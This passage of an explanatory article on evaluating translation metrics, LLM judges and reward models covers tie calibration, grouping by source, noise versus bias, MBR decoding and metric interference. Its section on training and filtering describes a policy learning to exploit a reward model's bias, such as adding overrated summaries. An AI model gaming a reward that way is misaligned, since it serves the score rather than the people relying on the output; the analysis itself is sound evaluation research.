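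The loophole had already affected real results. MaTESe, a metric that finds errors and adds up their penalties, beat MetricX in 2022 by 0.281 to 0.270. But MaTESe's average covered only 773 sources, while MetricX's covered 1,133. On the same 773 sources, MetricX scored 0.296.

### Tie calibration

Counting ties creates a problem for regression metrics, which output decimals and almost never give two translations exactly the same score. In the English–German data, MetricX tied 0.7% of pairs and GEMBA with GPT-4 tied 69.6%. Deutsch and colleagues therefore treat two scores as tied if they differ by no more than a threshold ε. In tie calibration, they try every difference between the metric's scores as ε and keep the one that gives the highest accuracy.

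Suppose a regression metric predicts penalties of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 1.1 and 1.9 for the six translations above. Without calibration, it gets 9 of 15 pairs right, the same as Metric S. With a threshold of ε = 0.3, the first four translations count as tied and all 15 pairs are right. Calibration helps Metric S much less. Its scores are evenly spaced, so any threshold that creates correct ties also creates false ones, and the best threshold raises its count only from 9 to 10.

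The choice of statistic changed the order of the 2022 metrics considerably. These are some ranks among 18 for English–German:

| Metric | 2010 formula | τ_b | Accuracy with tie calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| COMET-22 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| MaTESe | 16 | 2 | 4 |
| GEMBA with GPT-4 | 15 | 1 | 6 |
| COMETKiwi | 6 | 12 | 8 |
| Same score for everything | 18 | 17 | 18 |

The 2010 formula counts a metric's tie as a mistake if the annotators saw a difference. Breaking MaTESe's ties at random would have raised its value from −0.46 to about 0.15.

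Calibrated accuracy is hard to interpret without a baseline. A scorer that gives everything the same score gets 53.4% on these data because so many pairs are tied, and MetricX, the best metric, gets 60.5%. The threshold also comes from the test data and may not suit other data. For the metric BLEURT, the English–German thresholds from 2021 and 2022 were almost interchangeable, but the Chinese–English ones were not, probably because the share of tied pairs rose from 23% to 41%.

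### Grouping by source

Researchers can compare each translation only with others of the same source, or pool all the translations and compare everything with everything. With N systems and M sources, the share of pooled pairs that have the same source is

(N − 1) / (NM − 1)

In the 2022 English–German data, which has 14 systems and 1,315 sources, 0.07% of the pairs in a pooled statistic compare translations of the same sentence. The rest compare translations of different sentences, so a metric can do well by detecting which sentences are hard to translate.

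In the previous section's example of an easy and a hard source, the source-only scorer correctly orders all four pairs with different sources and ties the two pairs that share a source. Its accuracy is therefore 67% when all pairs are pooled and 0% when pairs are grouped by source.

COMET-QE's rank among metrics depends heavily on how translations are grouped. Gao and colleagues calculated Pearson's r between 30 metrics and human scores on WMT's 2022 English–Russian data, grouping the translations in several ways. COMET-QE ranked fourth when they pooled all translations or grouped them by system, but 23rd when they grouped them by source. Grouping by system compares a system's translations of different sentences with each other, so a metric can still benefit from recognising hard sources.

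Grouping by source is right for a scorer that will choose among translations of one sentence. But a translation company may use QE to decide which sentences to send to a human editor. That requires comparing translations of different sentences, and it helps to know which sentences are hard. A pooled statistic fits that purpose better, provided that the evaluation also includes a source-only baseline.

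### What a score difference is worth

A developer can know from a statistic that one metric is better than another and still not know whether an improvement of two points matters. Mathur and colleagues checked this for BLEU on 1,362 pairs of systems from 2019. Human judges confirmed gains of one or two BLEU points, the size most published papers reported, only about half the time. When the difference was three to five points, the two systems were still of similar quality in about a quarter of the pairs. BLEU also missed real differences, since people preferred one system in half the pairs where BLEU found no significant difference.

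Lavie and colleagues calculated thresholds for newer metrics from the 14 language pairs with references in the 2025 evaluation. For each pair of systems, they tested whether the difference in human scores was significant at the 5% level. They then fitted a curve that estimates the probability of a significant human difference from the difference in metric scores, and set the threshold where that probability reaches 80%. They repeated the procedure with significance tests on the metric's own scores.

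| Metric | Difference needed for human significance | Difference needed for the metric's own significance |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 3.0 | 0.87 |
| TASER-Ref | 4.2 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 6.1 | 1.5 |
| MetricX-25, without references | 2.4 | 0.45 |
| COMETKiwi22 | 0.048 | 0.0046 |

TASER-Ref, which uses OpenAI's reasoning model o3 to judge translations, ranked systems more accurately than BLEU, with a soft pairwise accuracy (SPA) of 0.846 compared with 0.770. The score difference needed to distinguish two systems is larger for TASER-Ref than for BLEU only because its scores are spread differently.

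A COMETKiwi22 difference of 0.005 is probably not due to the choice of test sentences, but it has to be ten times larger before people are likely to see a difference between the systems. A significance test on metric scores shows only that the metric scores one system higher. Lavie and colleagues offer these thresholds as a rough guide and warn against using them in place of significance tests or human evaluation.

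### Scores in different languages

A multilingual system's overall score is usually the average of its scores in each language. This assumes that a given score means the same quality in every language. *XQ-MEval* (2026) tested this assumption using 102 English sentences with professional translations into nine languages. GPT-4o inserted major errors into the translations, such as omissions or mistranslations, and native speakers removed unsuitable examples. *XQ-MEval* then combined the errors to make translations with zero to five major errors each, so that a German and a Lao translation with two errors had the same MQM penalty.

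The nine metrics tested gave translations of equal quality different scores in different languages, and an extra error lowered the score more in some languages than in others. An average across languages therefore gives more weight to errors in the languages where each error lowers the score more. A fixed cutoff, such as keeping every translation that scores above 0.8, would also be stricter in some languages than in others.

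The proposed remedy is to normalize each language's scores so that their distributions match. Normalizing on ordinary translations would also remove real differences in quality between languages, so it helps that *XQ-MEval* has translations of equal quality. But its errors are artificial, and translations with equal MQM penalties may not seem equally bad to readers of different languages.

### Adequacy against fluency

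The systems in a test set also affect which kind of metric wins. An MQM score includes both adequacy errors and fluency errors. If the systems differ mainly in adequacy, the human ranking will mostly follow adequacy, and metrics that are sensitive to meaning will agree with it best. Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, measure this with a balance parameter:

β = σ_a² / (σ_a² + σ_f²)

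σ_a² and σ_f² are the variances of the systems' adequacy and fluency penalties. Suppose three systems have adequacy penalties of 1, 3 and 5 and fluency penalties of 2, 2.5 and 3. The variances are 2.67 and 0.17, so β is 0.94. A metric that ignored fluency would look excellent on this test. It could do badly the next year if all the systems conveyed the meaning well and differed mostly in style.

The balance varies considerably between WMT data sets, and nobody chose it deliberately. Shayegh and Kazemi let evaluators set it by weighting the systems. Their algorithm finds the weights closest to equal that produce the desired β. In the weighted version of SPA, each pair of systems counts in proportion to the product of the two systems' weights. A developer of medical translation could set a high β to favor metrics that detect changes in meaning. The method can't reach every value of β, because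 weighting can't create differences in fluency that the systems don't have.

### Annotation saved

Gao and colleagues judge a metric by how much human annotation it saves. Suppose people have rated two systems on L segments, and a metric has scored those and U further segments. Let d be the difference between the systems' human scores on a segment and f the difference between their metric scores. The estimated quality difference is

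(1/L) × Σ_rated (d − λf) + (λ/U) × Σ_unrated f

The first sum covers the rated segments and the second the unrated ones. λ sets how much the metric contributes. Any constant bias in the metric has opposite signs in the two sums, so it cancels on average, and the metric is then used only to reduce random error. If there are many more unrated than rated segments, the share of annotation the metric saves for a pair of systems is roughly the squared correlation between d and f. For example, a correlation of 0.4 saves 16% of the annotation. The Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio (PPSR) is the average of this share over all pairs of systems.

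The savings are small, even for metrics that do very well on other statistics. These are results for WMT's 2022 English–German data:

| Metric | Pearson, systems | SPA | Annotation saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX XL, trained on MQM | 0.939 | 0.819 | 15.5% |
| COMETKiwi | 0.885 | 0.785 | 10.1% |
| COMET-20 | 0.964 | 0.848 | 9.1% |
| BLEU | 0.685 | 0.708 | 1.3% |

COMET-20 has the highest SPA of all 31 metrics but ranks tenth by annotation saved. Across five WMT data sets from 2022 and 2023, the best metric saved between 9% and 19% of annotation. A saving of 15.5% reduces the number of rated segments an evaluation needs from 1,000 to 845.

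Using only a metric requires no human annotation but can give false confidence. When Gao and colleagues calculated 95% confidence intervals from GEMBA scores alone, the intervals contained the true difference about 30% of the time. PPSR does not measure agreement, because it squares the correlation and so loses its sign. A metric that consistently preferred the worse translation would save as much annotation as one that consistently preferred the better translation.

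All these statistics require some human ratings. *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (Eigler, Libovický and Hurych, 2026) tried to do without them by having language models damage correct texts to six specified degrees and checking whether metrics ranked the results by how damaged they were. For answers to Czech questions, this method ranked the metrics almost as human ratings did, with correlations up to 0.96. For English–Czech translation, the correlations were only 0.28 to 0.49, so the method cannot yet replace human ratings of translations.

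### Rewards for different prompts

Comparing scores across prompts is a greater problem for reward models than for metrics trained on absolute ratings. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on differences between rewards, so adding a constant to the rewards of all answers to one prompt leaves the loss unchanged. The constant can be different for every prompt, and nothing in the training data determines it. In practice, one network scores all the prompts, so the constants are unlikely to be completely arbitrary, but training doesn't make them comparable.

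Suppose two messages declining a wedding invitation have rewards of 1.2 and −0.3, and two summaries of a report have rewards of 4.0 and 2.5. The gap is 1.5 in both cases, so the predicted preference is equally strong for both prompts. The summaries' higher rewards don't show that they are better answers, because the rewards for each prompt can include an arbitrary constant. This constant doesn't affect best-of-n, which compares answers to one prompt. It also cancels when two language models are compared by their average rewards on the same prompts.

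Using one reward threshold to filter answers across prompts is not safe. If a developer keeps every answer with a reward above 1 as training data, the warm message and both summaries pass. Subtracting 4 from the rewards of both summaries would leave the reward model's training loss unchanged, but neither summary would pass. The filter may therefore select certain kinds of prompt instead of good answers.

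Subtracting the average reward of several answers to the same prompt removes the constant, but it also removes any information about whether those answers were good, so the best of five bad answers would still look good. Absolute ratings for some answers would help more, because they give the model a fixed scale to learn. They don't guarantee comparable scores, as the results across languages show for translation metrics. The developer should therefore also check whether answers with similar human ratings get similar rewards on different kinds of prompt.

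As with QE, the right test for a reward model depends on how the model will be used. Accuracy on pairs of answers to the same prompt corresponds to grouping translations by source in QE, and it suits best-of-n selection. It doesn't reveal errors in the constant added to all scores for a prompt, because that constant cancels in every pair. A reward model that will filter data needs a pooled test against absolute ratings, with a prompt-only baseline to show how much of the agreement comes from recognising easy prompts.

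## Why metrics rank systems better than single translations

Most metrics are better at choosing between two translation systems than at choosing between two translations of the same sentence. The subtitle of the report on WMT's 2019 metrics task lists individual segments as one of two "big challenges". In the 2022 data that Tan and Monz used, COMET-22 agreed with the human ranking on 82.8% of system pairs but only 54.5% of pairs of individual translations.

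The cause must lie partly in the task and not only in the metrics, because people show the same pattern. When two groups of professional translators judged WMT's 2020 systems for Freitag and colleagues, they ranked the systems almost identically but agreed much less on individual segments.

### The 2025 ranking

Lavie and colleagues ranked auto-raters separately on systems and on individual translations. These are some of their results for the 14 language pairs with references, where auto-raters with no significant difference can share a rank:

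| Auto-rater | Systems (SPA) | Rank | Individual translations (accuracy with ties) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 0.849 | 1 | 0.489 | 18 |
| TASER-Ref | 0.846 | 1 | 0.549 | 5 |
| Claude 4, prompted | 0.833 | 2 | 0.352 | 31 |
| GEMBA v2 | 0.811 | 3 | 0.533 | 9 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.791 | 4 | 0.558 | 1 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 4 | 0.554 | 2 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 6 | 0.543 | 6 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 9 | 0.539 | 8 |
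| COMETKiwi22 | 0.526 | 18 | 0.484 | 20 |

GPT-4.1 was among the best at ranking systems but only average on individual translations. Its ranks are safer to compare than its scores, because the two columns use different statistics with different chance levels. A scorer with no skill gets about 0.5 for systems. For individual translations, annotators tied about 19% of the pairs, so a scorer that always picked a random winner would be right on half of the other 81%, or about 0.40. The 0.36 difference between GPT-4.1's scores therefore doesn't measure how much worse it does on individual translations.

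Claude 4 did worse than random choice on individual translations, although it ranked systems very well. Ties probably explain much of this. A language model asked for a score from 0 to 100 often reuses a few round numbers, and the accuracy statistic counts a tie as a mistake whenever the annotators saw a difference. Suppose a judge gives tied scores to half of all pairs, matching human ties in a quarter of those cases, and orders 70% of the remaining pairs correctly. Its accuracy is then 0.35 + 0.125, or 0.475, even though its scores are useful when they differ. Averages over hundreds of segments almost never tie, so coarse scores do little harm at the system level. GEMBA v2, which combines ten runs to give finer scores, reached an accuracy of 0.533 on individual translations with GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller model than GPT-4.1.

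### Why simple metrics did so well

Trained metrics led at the segment level in earlier years, but in 2025 the top three ranks were held by YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore, none of which is trained on human ratings. chrF counts the short character sequences that a translation shares with the reference, while YiSi-1 and BERTScore compare the two texts using word representations from a pretrained language model.

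Lavie and colleagues found this surprising and offer several possible reasons. They had deliberately chosen difficult source texts. The segments were paragraph-length, so there were fewer to score in each language pair. The evaluation also covered more kinds of language pair than before, with a wider range of translation quality. In all these respects, the test data would be unlike the training data of a metric that learned from earlier years' ratings of ordinary sentences, whereas counting shared characters works much the same way on any text.

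Some translation systems had also been tuned on metrics like COMET, which makes those metrics score them too highly. Without these systems, COMET-22's system-level result rose from 0.709 to 0.770, still slightly below YiSi-1's 0.789.

Good references seem to have mattered too. Lavie and colleagues compared language pairs where evaluators ranked the human reference first with pairs where they ranked it low. The system-level results of YiSi-1, chrF, BLEU and BERTScore were about 0.15 lower on the pairs with poor references. The result of GPT-4.1, which doesn't use references, was only 0.03 lower.

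The choice of segments may also have helped chrF. The organisers had people annotate only the half of the segments that systems had translated most differently, as measured by chrF, to avoid paying for judgments of near-identical translations. Lavie and colleagues do not list this as a cause, and they say the result needs more analysis.

### The 2026 ranking

Machine Translate's *WMT26*, a page with the conference programme, lists the organisers' findings from October 2026 under the subtitle "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators". *Hy-MT3* reprints some of the results for eight priority language pairs:

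| Auto-rater | Uses a reference | Systems (SPA) | Individual translations (PDP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | no | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | no | 0.920 | 0.735 |
| chrF | yes | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | no | 0.884 | 0.510 |
| COMET-22 | yes | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| xCOMET XXL | yes | 0.822 | 0.540 |
| COMETKiwi22 | no | 0.724 | 0.426 |

Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP) correlates the differences between a metric's scores with the differences between human scores, for translations that an annotator saw on the same screen. Strong language models now lead on both individual translations and systems, without using references.

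It is hard to say how much of this is progress. The models are newer, but PDP also penalizes judges less for often giving the same score, since a tie loses little credit when the human scores are close. The human scores came from contrastive ESA. The references were different too, because WMT used post-edited machine translations or synthetic references and no longer had people translate from scratch.

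The order of the metrics still depends on whether they are judged on individual translations or on systems. COMET-22 was slightly better than chrF on individual translations but clearly worse on systems. Llama 3.3 was much worse than COMET-22 on individual translations but better on systems. Guttmann and colleagues had found a similar pattern in the 2025 data, where prompted open models of about 30 billion parameters were better than MetricX-25 at ranking systems but worse on individual translations.

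Developers sometimes overlook this distinction. *North Small Translate* (2026), which describes a translation model from Cohere, cites the 2025 evaluation as evidence that metrics like xCOMET and MetricX no longer correlate well with human judgment and that strong frontier models excel. It therefore uses GPT-5.6 Sol as its judge. The 2025 results support using such a judge to compare systems, as *North Small Translate* does, but not to evaluate individual translations, where MetricX-25 ranked above GPT-4.1.

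### Averaging removes noise but not bias

A simple model explains most of the gap between the two levels. Suppose system A is better than system B by the same amount δ on every segment. When a metric compares their translations of one segment, it makes a random error with standard deviation σ. It may also have a bias b, which is the same on every segment and is negative if the metric favors B. If the random errors are independent and normally distributed, the probability that the metric ranks A first after averaging over n segments is

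P(correct) = Φ(√n × (δ + b) / σ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns 0 into 50%, 1 into 84% and 2 into 98%. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of n, so with 400 segments it is one twentieth of the error in a single comparison. The table assumes a true gap of 0.2σ:

| Segments averaged | No bias | Bias of 0.3σ towards B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 46% |
| 25 | 84% | 31% |
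| 100 | 98% | 16% |
| 400 | over 99.99% | 2% |

Averaging over many segments makes an unbiased metric almost always right about which system is better, even if it barely beats a coin flip on one segment, but with the bias, the same averaging makes the metric almost always wrong. The two metrics are hard to tell apart from a single comparison, and a significance test on the biased metric's scores would show a clear win for B.

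Several biases of this kind have appeared in evaluations. When Freitag and colleagues added human translations to the 2020 systems, the metrics' agreement with people fell sharply because the metrics underrated human translations in general. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that its automatic ranking may favor systems that choose their outputs with a metric. Kim and colleagues offer two explanations for their judge's ranking of the human entries in 2026. The judge may score polished work higher than first drafts, or it may score translations more leniently when they follow the structure of the source, as post-edited machine translations do, and mark down the freer choices of a person translating from scratch. If the second explanation is right, every segment by a free translator scores slightly too low, and a larger test set won't correct the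 bias.

Errors can also lie between pure noise and pure bias. Take 400 segments from 40 documents, ten from each. A metric that misjudges the tone of a document will probably make related errors on all ten of its segments. If errors within a document have a correlation of 0.3, the effective number of independent segments is

400 / (1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3) ≈ 108

In the example without bias, this would still rank the systems correctly 98% of the time. With a smaller gap between the systems, the loss would matter more.

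The model ignores the fact that the better system does not translate every sentence better. At the system level, this variation is more noise to average out, but at the segment level it is what the metric has to predict. A metric can therefore be good at one task and poor at the other. COMET-22 may make smaller random errors than chrF but have stronger biases for or against particular systems, which would explain their reversed order in 2026.

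### Other causes of low agreement on single translations

Human ratings are noisy too. In a test described in *Hy-MT3*, ten professional annotators scored 651 translations between Chinese and English from 0 to 100. The ten scores for each translation had an average standard deviation of 15.57 points. If ratings of two translations vary independently by that much, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 22 points. A true gap of 4.4 points is then the 0.2σ in the example, and comparing one human rating of each translation would identify the better one 58% of the time. This figure should be somewhat higher when the same person rates both, because that person's general leniency cancels out.

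Several ratings per translation would reduce this noise, but most translations in the 2026 human data described in *In the Blind* have only one. The score treated as correct for a single translation is therefore usually one person's opinion, while system averages combine hundreds of them.

Better translation systems make the problem worse. If true quality has variance σ_q² across translations and an annotator's random error has variance σ_e², the expected correlation between two annotators is

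r = σ_q² / (σ_q² + σ_e²)

If annotators' errors have a standard deviation of 10 points and the translations' true quality has a standard deviation of 20, the correlation between two annotators' scores is 0.80. If all the translations are good and the standard deviation of their quality is only 5 points, the correlation drops to 0.20, even though the annotators are just as careful. A metric's agreement with the annotators falls for the same reason. *North Small Translate* calls WMT24++, a widely used test set, mostly "solved" by the best systems, so most of the differences left to measure on it are small.

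System rankings can also be unreliable when the systems are close in quality. Popov and colleagues found that different evaluation schemes and metrics ranked their systems inconsistently. They argue that combining several qualities into one score always favors some of them. A scheme that favors accuracy does so on every segment, so averaging over more segments doesn't remove the bias.

The effect of longer segments is less clear. A paragraph may contain both a mistranslated name and an excellent rendering of a joke, and people can reasonably disagree about how to weigh them. But a paragraph score averages over several sentences, which should remove some noise. One team in the 2025 evaluation tried to avoid the problem with SEGALE-QE, which splits the paragraphs, matches each source sentence to its translation and averages MetricX scores over the sentences. It scored 0.509 on individual translations,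 compared with 0.524 for MetricX-25 without references. Matching errors may have hidden a benefit, but the result gives little reason to think length alone was the problem.

### A second annotator as a metric

Some language models already agree with human scores better than a second human annotator does, so agreement between two people is not a ceiling for a metric. Guttmann and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash did this for both systems and individual translations, while Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL did it only for systems.

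In 2025, Lorenzo Proietti and colleagues started a debate about such results by adding human annotators to WMT's rankings of metrics. They found that the best metrics often ranked as high as the annotators or higher. They discussed whether this meant metrics had reached human parity, gave several reasons for caution, and asked whether the field could still measure improvements.

A little arithmetic shows why a metric can pass the supposed ceiling. Suppose that two annotators make independent errors of the same size and that their scores have a correlation of r. Each annotator's scores then have a correlation of √r with true quality. A metric whose correlation with true quality is ρ will have a correlation of ρ√r with one annotator's scores. The 2024 study of ESA found r = 0.48, which gives:

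| Scorer | Correlation with true quality | Correlation with one annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Second annotator | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| Good metric | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Perfect metric | 1.00 | 0.69 |

Both annotators' random errors lower their agreement with each other, while only the first annotator's errors lower a perfect metric's agreement with that annotator. The real ceiling for a metric is therefore 0.69. Averaging two annotators' scores would raise it to about 0.81.

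A metric that beats the second annotator is more accurate than a single annotator if the errors are independent, but they may not be. Annotators who read quickly tend to miss the same fluent mistranslations, and a metric trained on their ratings can learn to miss them too. Its agreement with another hurried annotator will then overstate its accuracy, because both make the same errors.

The test in *Hy-MT3* has some of these difficulties. Translation experts revised the ten annotators' scores, and the average of the revised scores was the standard. TransRubric, the paper's LLM judge, chose the same translation as the standard in 59.9% of the 651 pairs. The annotators averaged 54.7%, and only three did better than the judge, the best with 61.3%. The standard was built from the annotators' own scores, which may have favored them, but each annotator worked alone, while each TransRubric score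 is the mean of two language models' scores. The sampling error of each percentage is around two points, so the differences among the top four raters are weak evidence of which is better.

*Hy-MT3* also reports that TransRubric's scores were far more stable than people's, with an average standard deviation of 3.31 points across its ten scores for a translation, compared with 15.57 for the annotators. But this compares ten runs of one judge with ten different people. A low standard deviation also doesn't show that scores are accurate, since someone who gave every translation 70 would have a standard deviation of zero. The ten runs share any biases the judge has, so their agreement can't reveal those biases.

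The human standard also depends on the annotators. A metric that beats a hurried annotator might lose to one of the slower, more careful annotators in the study by Popov and colleagues. Average agreement can hide the failures that matter most. On English–Serbian in 2025, the second annotator was clearly better than any auto-rater at detecting catastrophic translations.

### Training, filtering and single verdicts

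Reward models face the same division between noise and bias. The score of an answer can be written as

r = q + b + e

where q is the answer's true quality, b is a bias that similar answers share, and e is a random error that averages zero. Reinforcement learning changes the policy in directions that raise the average reward over many prompts. The random errors largely cancel in that average, but the bias doesn't, so the policy learns to raise q + b.

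Suppose the random errors in a reward model's scores have a standard deviation of 1 point. Checking the arithmetic improves an answer's true quality by 0.1 points. Adding a long summary doesn't improve the answer, but the reward model scores it 0.2 points higher. With 5,000 answers that have one of these habits and 5,000 that don't, the random error in the average difference is only about 0.02 points. Both effects are then easy to detect, and training favors adding summaries more strongly than checking the arithmetic. Random errors mainly slow learning. If their variance equals that of true quality, training needs roughly twice as many answers to find the direction of improvement as well as it would without them. More answers average out these errors but don't remove the extra reward for summaries, which only becomes clearer.

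Even the noise in a reward model's scores averages out only across different prompts and answers. The model normally gives the same answer the same score every time, so its errors don't cancel when the policy sees a small set of prompts over and over. This is a reason to use many varied prompts, especially when the reward model is noisy. Errors also cancel less when the highest-scoring answer is chosen, because this favors answers whose scores are too high.

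A filter accepts or rejects each item separately. Suppose a developer keeps the better-scoring half of a set of answers, and the scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality. If both are normally distributed, the average quality of the kept answers rises by 0.4 standard deviations, but a third of them are still in the worse half of the original set by true quality. This may be acceptable for training data, since the policy learns from the whole set. It is a bigger problem for a company that publishes the translations that pass, because each reader sees one translation, not the average. WMT's new task of detecting error-free segments tests this use, since the goal is to find translations that need no further human work.

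A judge that gives a single verdict can't average over many items, but it can score the same item several times. Averaging those scores reduces the part of the error that varies between runs, which may already be small. Averaging ten TransRubric runs would reduce the standard deviation from 3.31 points to about 1, but any shared bias would remain. Combining different models can help more if their errors differ, though this isn't guaranteed. The ensemble bytepop_pro10 scored 0.733 on individual translations in 2026, about the same as Gemini 3.6 Flash alone. For important verdicts, a developer should therefore compare a sample of the judge's decisions with those of careful human reviewers, and send cases with scores close to the cutoff to people.

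## Choosing outputs by the metric

Using a metric to choose among several candidates can improve translations without changing the translation model. Otherwise, translation programs usually look for a translation with a high probability under the model. Greedy decoding, for example, adds the most probable next token at each step. But Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2022) found in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* that this probability correlates only weakly with translation quality.

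Choosing by score also favors candidates that the metric overrates, so the winner's score is a poor guide to how much quality has improved.

### QE reranking and MBR decoding

In QE reranking, a QE model scores each candidate against the source x:

ŷ = argmax_{y ∈ C} QE(x, y)

C is the set of N candidates, and argmax picks the one with the highest value.

MBR decoding instead uses a metric u(y, y′) that compares a translation y with a reference y′. A new text has no reference, so the candidates take its place:

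1. The translation model samples N candidates.
2. The metric compares each candidate with every candidate, treating the second as the reference.
3. A program averages the results for each candidate.
4. The program outputs the candidate with the highest average.

ŷ = argmax_{y ∈ C} (1/N) × Σ_j u(y, y_j)

The average estimates how similar y is to a translation drawn at random from the model. If low similarity counts as a loss, the chosen candidate has the lowest expected loss, or Bayes risk.

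Here are three translations of the Italian sentence about Thursday's meeting. The metric is the F1 of shared words. The averages exclude each candidate's comparison with itself, but including it would not change the order.

| Candidate | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "The meeting is on Thursday, so we still have time." | – | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| B: "The meeting is Thursday, so there is still time." | 0.74 | – | 0.63 | 0.68 |
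| C: "The meeting is on Tuesday, so we still have time." | 0.90 | 0.63 | – | 0.77 |

MBR correctly chooses A, but C comes second despite having the wrong day, because it differs from A by only one word. If "Tuesday" and "Thursday" were swapped in every candidate, most would have the wrong day and MBR would choose one of them. A QE model might catch the error because it compares each candidate with the source.

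MBR is also more expensive. Twenty candidates need 20 QE scores but 400 comparisons for MBR, and 1,024 candidates need over a million comparisons.

In *When is more search useful?*, Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins (2026) sampled 1,024 translations of each test sentence to find out how many candidates are worth generating. With one small translation model, about 60% of sentences had reached at least 95% of their possible gain by 128 candidates, while the rest were still improving. The gain was largest for sentences where the model's next-token predictions were most uncertain.

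The candidates can be successive revisions instead of independent samples, and the scorer can be a general language model. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026), a language model translates a text and is then asked to translate it again "to make it better". An LLM judge compares the candidates in pairs and picks the more accurate one. In a test with GPT-4o-mini, this produced better translations for the same budget than judging independent samples or revising without a judge.

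### How much the best of 20 gains

Suppose that a metric's scores and the true quality of the candidates are both normally distributed, with a correlation of ρ. If both are standardized, a candidate with score m has an expected quality of ρm. The highest of 20 standard normal values is 1.87 on average, so the chosen candidate gains

- 1.87 standard deviations in score
- ρ × 1.87 standard deviations in quality, or 0.93 if ρ is 0.5.

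The unstandardized scores show where the rest of the gain comes from. Let the score be m = q + e, where the quality q has a variance of 1 and the error e has a variance of 3, which gives a correlation of 0.5 between score and quality. The chosen candidate's score is 3.73 points above average. Quality accounts for 0.93 of those points, so the candidate is better than average, but error accounts for the other 2.80, or three quarters of its apparent advantage.

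This calculation uses the correlation among candidates for a single source, which is often lower than the correlation over a whole test set. The gain also depends on how much the candidates differ in quality, so there is none if they are all equally good. If their quality has a standard deviation of 4 points on a 100-point scale, a gain of 0.93 standard deviations is 3.7 points.

### Rare but very large errors

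With normally distributed errors, adding candidates always helps, but each one helps less than the last. Increasing the number of candidates from 20 to 1,000 raises the expected gain in quality from 0.93 to 1.62 standard deviations. This changes if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are much more common than in a normal distribution.

Suppose one candidate in 100 has a feature that makes the metric score it above all ordinary candidates. The table shows the chosen candidate's average quality, in standard deviations from the average, in two cases, one where these overrated candidates are of average quality and one where they are bad (2 standard deviations below average). The correlation for ordinary candidates is still 0.5.

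| Candidates | Chance of at least one overrated candidate | Normal errors only | Overrated candidates are average | Overrated candidates are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 18% | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 63% | 1.25 | 0.46 | −0.81 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 1.62 | 0.00 | −2.00 |

If the large errors are unrelated to quality, the benefit of choosing by the metric eventually disappears as n grows. If they occur on bad translations, choosing from many candidates does worse than taking one at random. The metric's scores keep rising in both cases, so they can't be used to detect the problem. An ordinary test of the metric may also miss it, since one bad case in 100 barely affects a correlation. A developer should therefore have people rate the chosen outputs at several values of n before settling on a large one.

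MBR gives some protection, because a strange candidate resembles few of the others. It doesn't help with faults that the metric overlooks in every comparison, such as COMET's weakness on numbers and names. In *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, Müller and Sennrich (2021) tested whether MBR would avoid older decoding methods' tendency to produce short translations with too many common words. They found that MBR's translations were still biased in length and word frequency, and traced these biases to the metrics used to choose the translations.

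### Metric interference

Metric interference is the use of the same metric, or a related one, both to improve a system and to evaluate it. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, measured its effects. They sampled 20 candidates per segment from Tower-v2, a 7-billion-parameter translation model, and chose among them by MBR with different metrics. These are some of the results for English–Chinese:

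| How the output was chosen | chrF | COMET | BLEURT | COMETKiwi | MetricX (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 43.23 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 1.40 |
| MBR with chrF | 43.45 | 87.15 | 72.78 | 81.16 | 1.42 |
| MBR with COMET | 39.75 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 1.30 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 38.91 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 1.29 |

The translations chosen with each metric scored highest on that metric. MBR with COMET raised COMET by 1.16 points, a difference that would normally mean people prefer the new system more than 90% of the time. But chrF fell by 3.48 points, and BLEURT also fell slightly.

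The automatic scores alone can't show whether the translations got better or worse. chrF fell, but it depends on the wording of the reference. COMETKiwi and MetricX rose, but they may share COMET's errors.

Comparing individual segments helps separate interference from real improvement. Pombal and colleagues first replaced the 7-billion-parameter model with a 70-billion-parameter one, without using any metric to choose outputs. In over 70% of segments, COMET and chrF agreed on whether the translation had improved. They then kept the small model and chose its outputs with COMET. Agreement dropped to about 63%, and in around a third of segments COMET rose while chrF fell. Even where chrF did not change, COMET rose by almost 2 points on average. Data from WMT's 2024 evaluation showed a similar distortion in the relationship between COMET and human scores.

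LLM judges had the same problem. For Chinese–English, the researchers used two language models built for evaluation, Prometheus 2 and InstructScore, as the metric in MBR. Choosing outputs with Prometheus 2 raised its own score from 3.54 to 4.06 but lowered COMET from 81.58 to 80.78 and chrF from 49.80 to 46.99. Choosing with InstructScore raised its score from −6.07 to −4.86 and also lowered COMET and chrF.

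### Why a related metric doesn't solve the problem

A common precaution is to choose outputs with one metric and evaluate them with another. Pombal and colleagues found that this isn't enough if the two metrics are related. Choosing with BLEURT also distorted COMET's scores, though less than choosing with COMET itself did. The correlation between the two metrics on individual segments was 0.75.

The earlier example shows how much the relation matters. A developer chooses the best of 20 candidates with metric 1, which raises true quality by 0.93 points, and evaluates the result with metric 2. Both metrics have an error variance of 3, and their errors have a correlation of c. The average gain according to metric 2 is then

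3.73 × (1 + 3c) / 4

| Correlation between the metrics' errors | True gain | Gain according to metric 2 |
|---|---|---|
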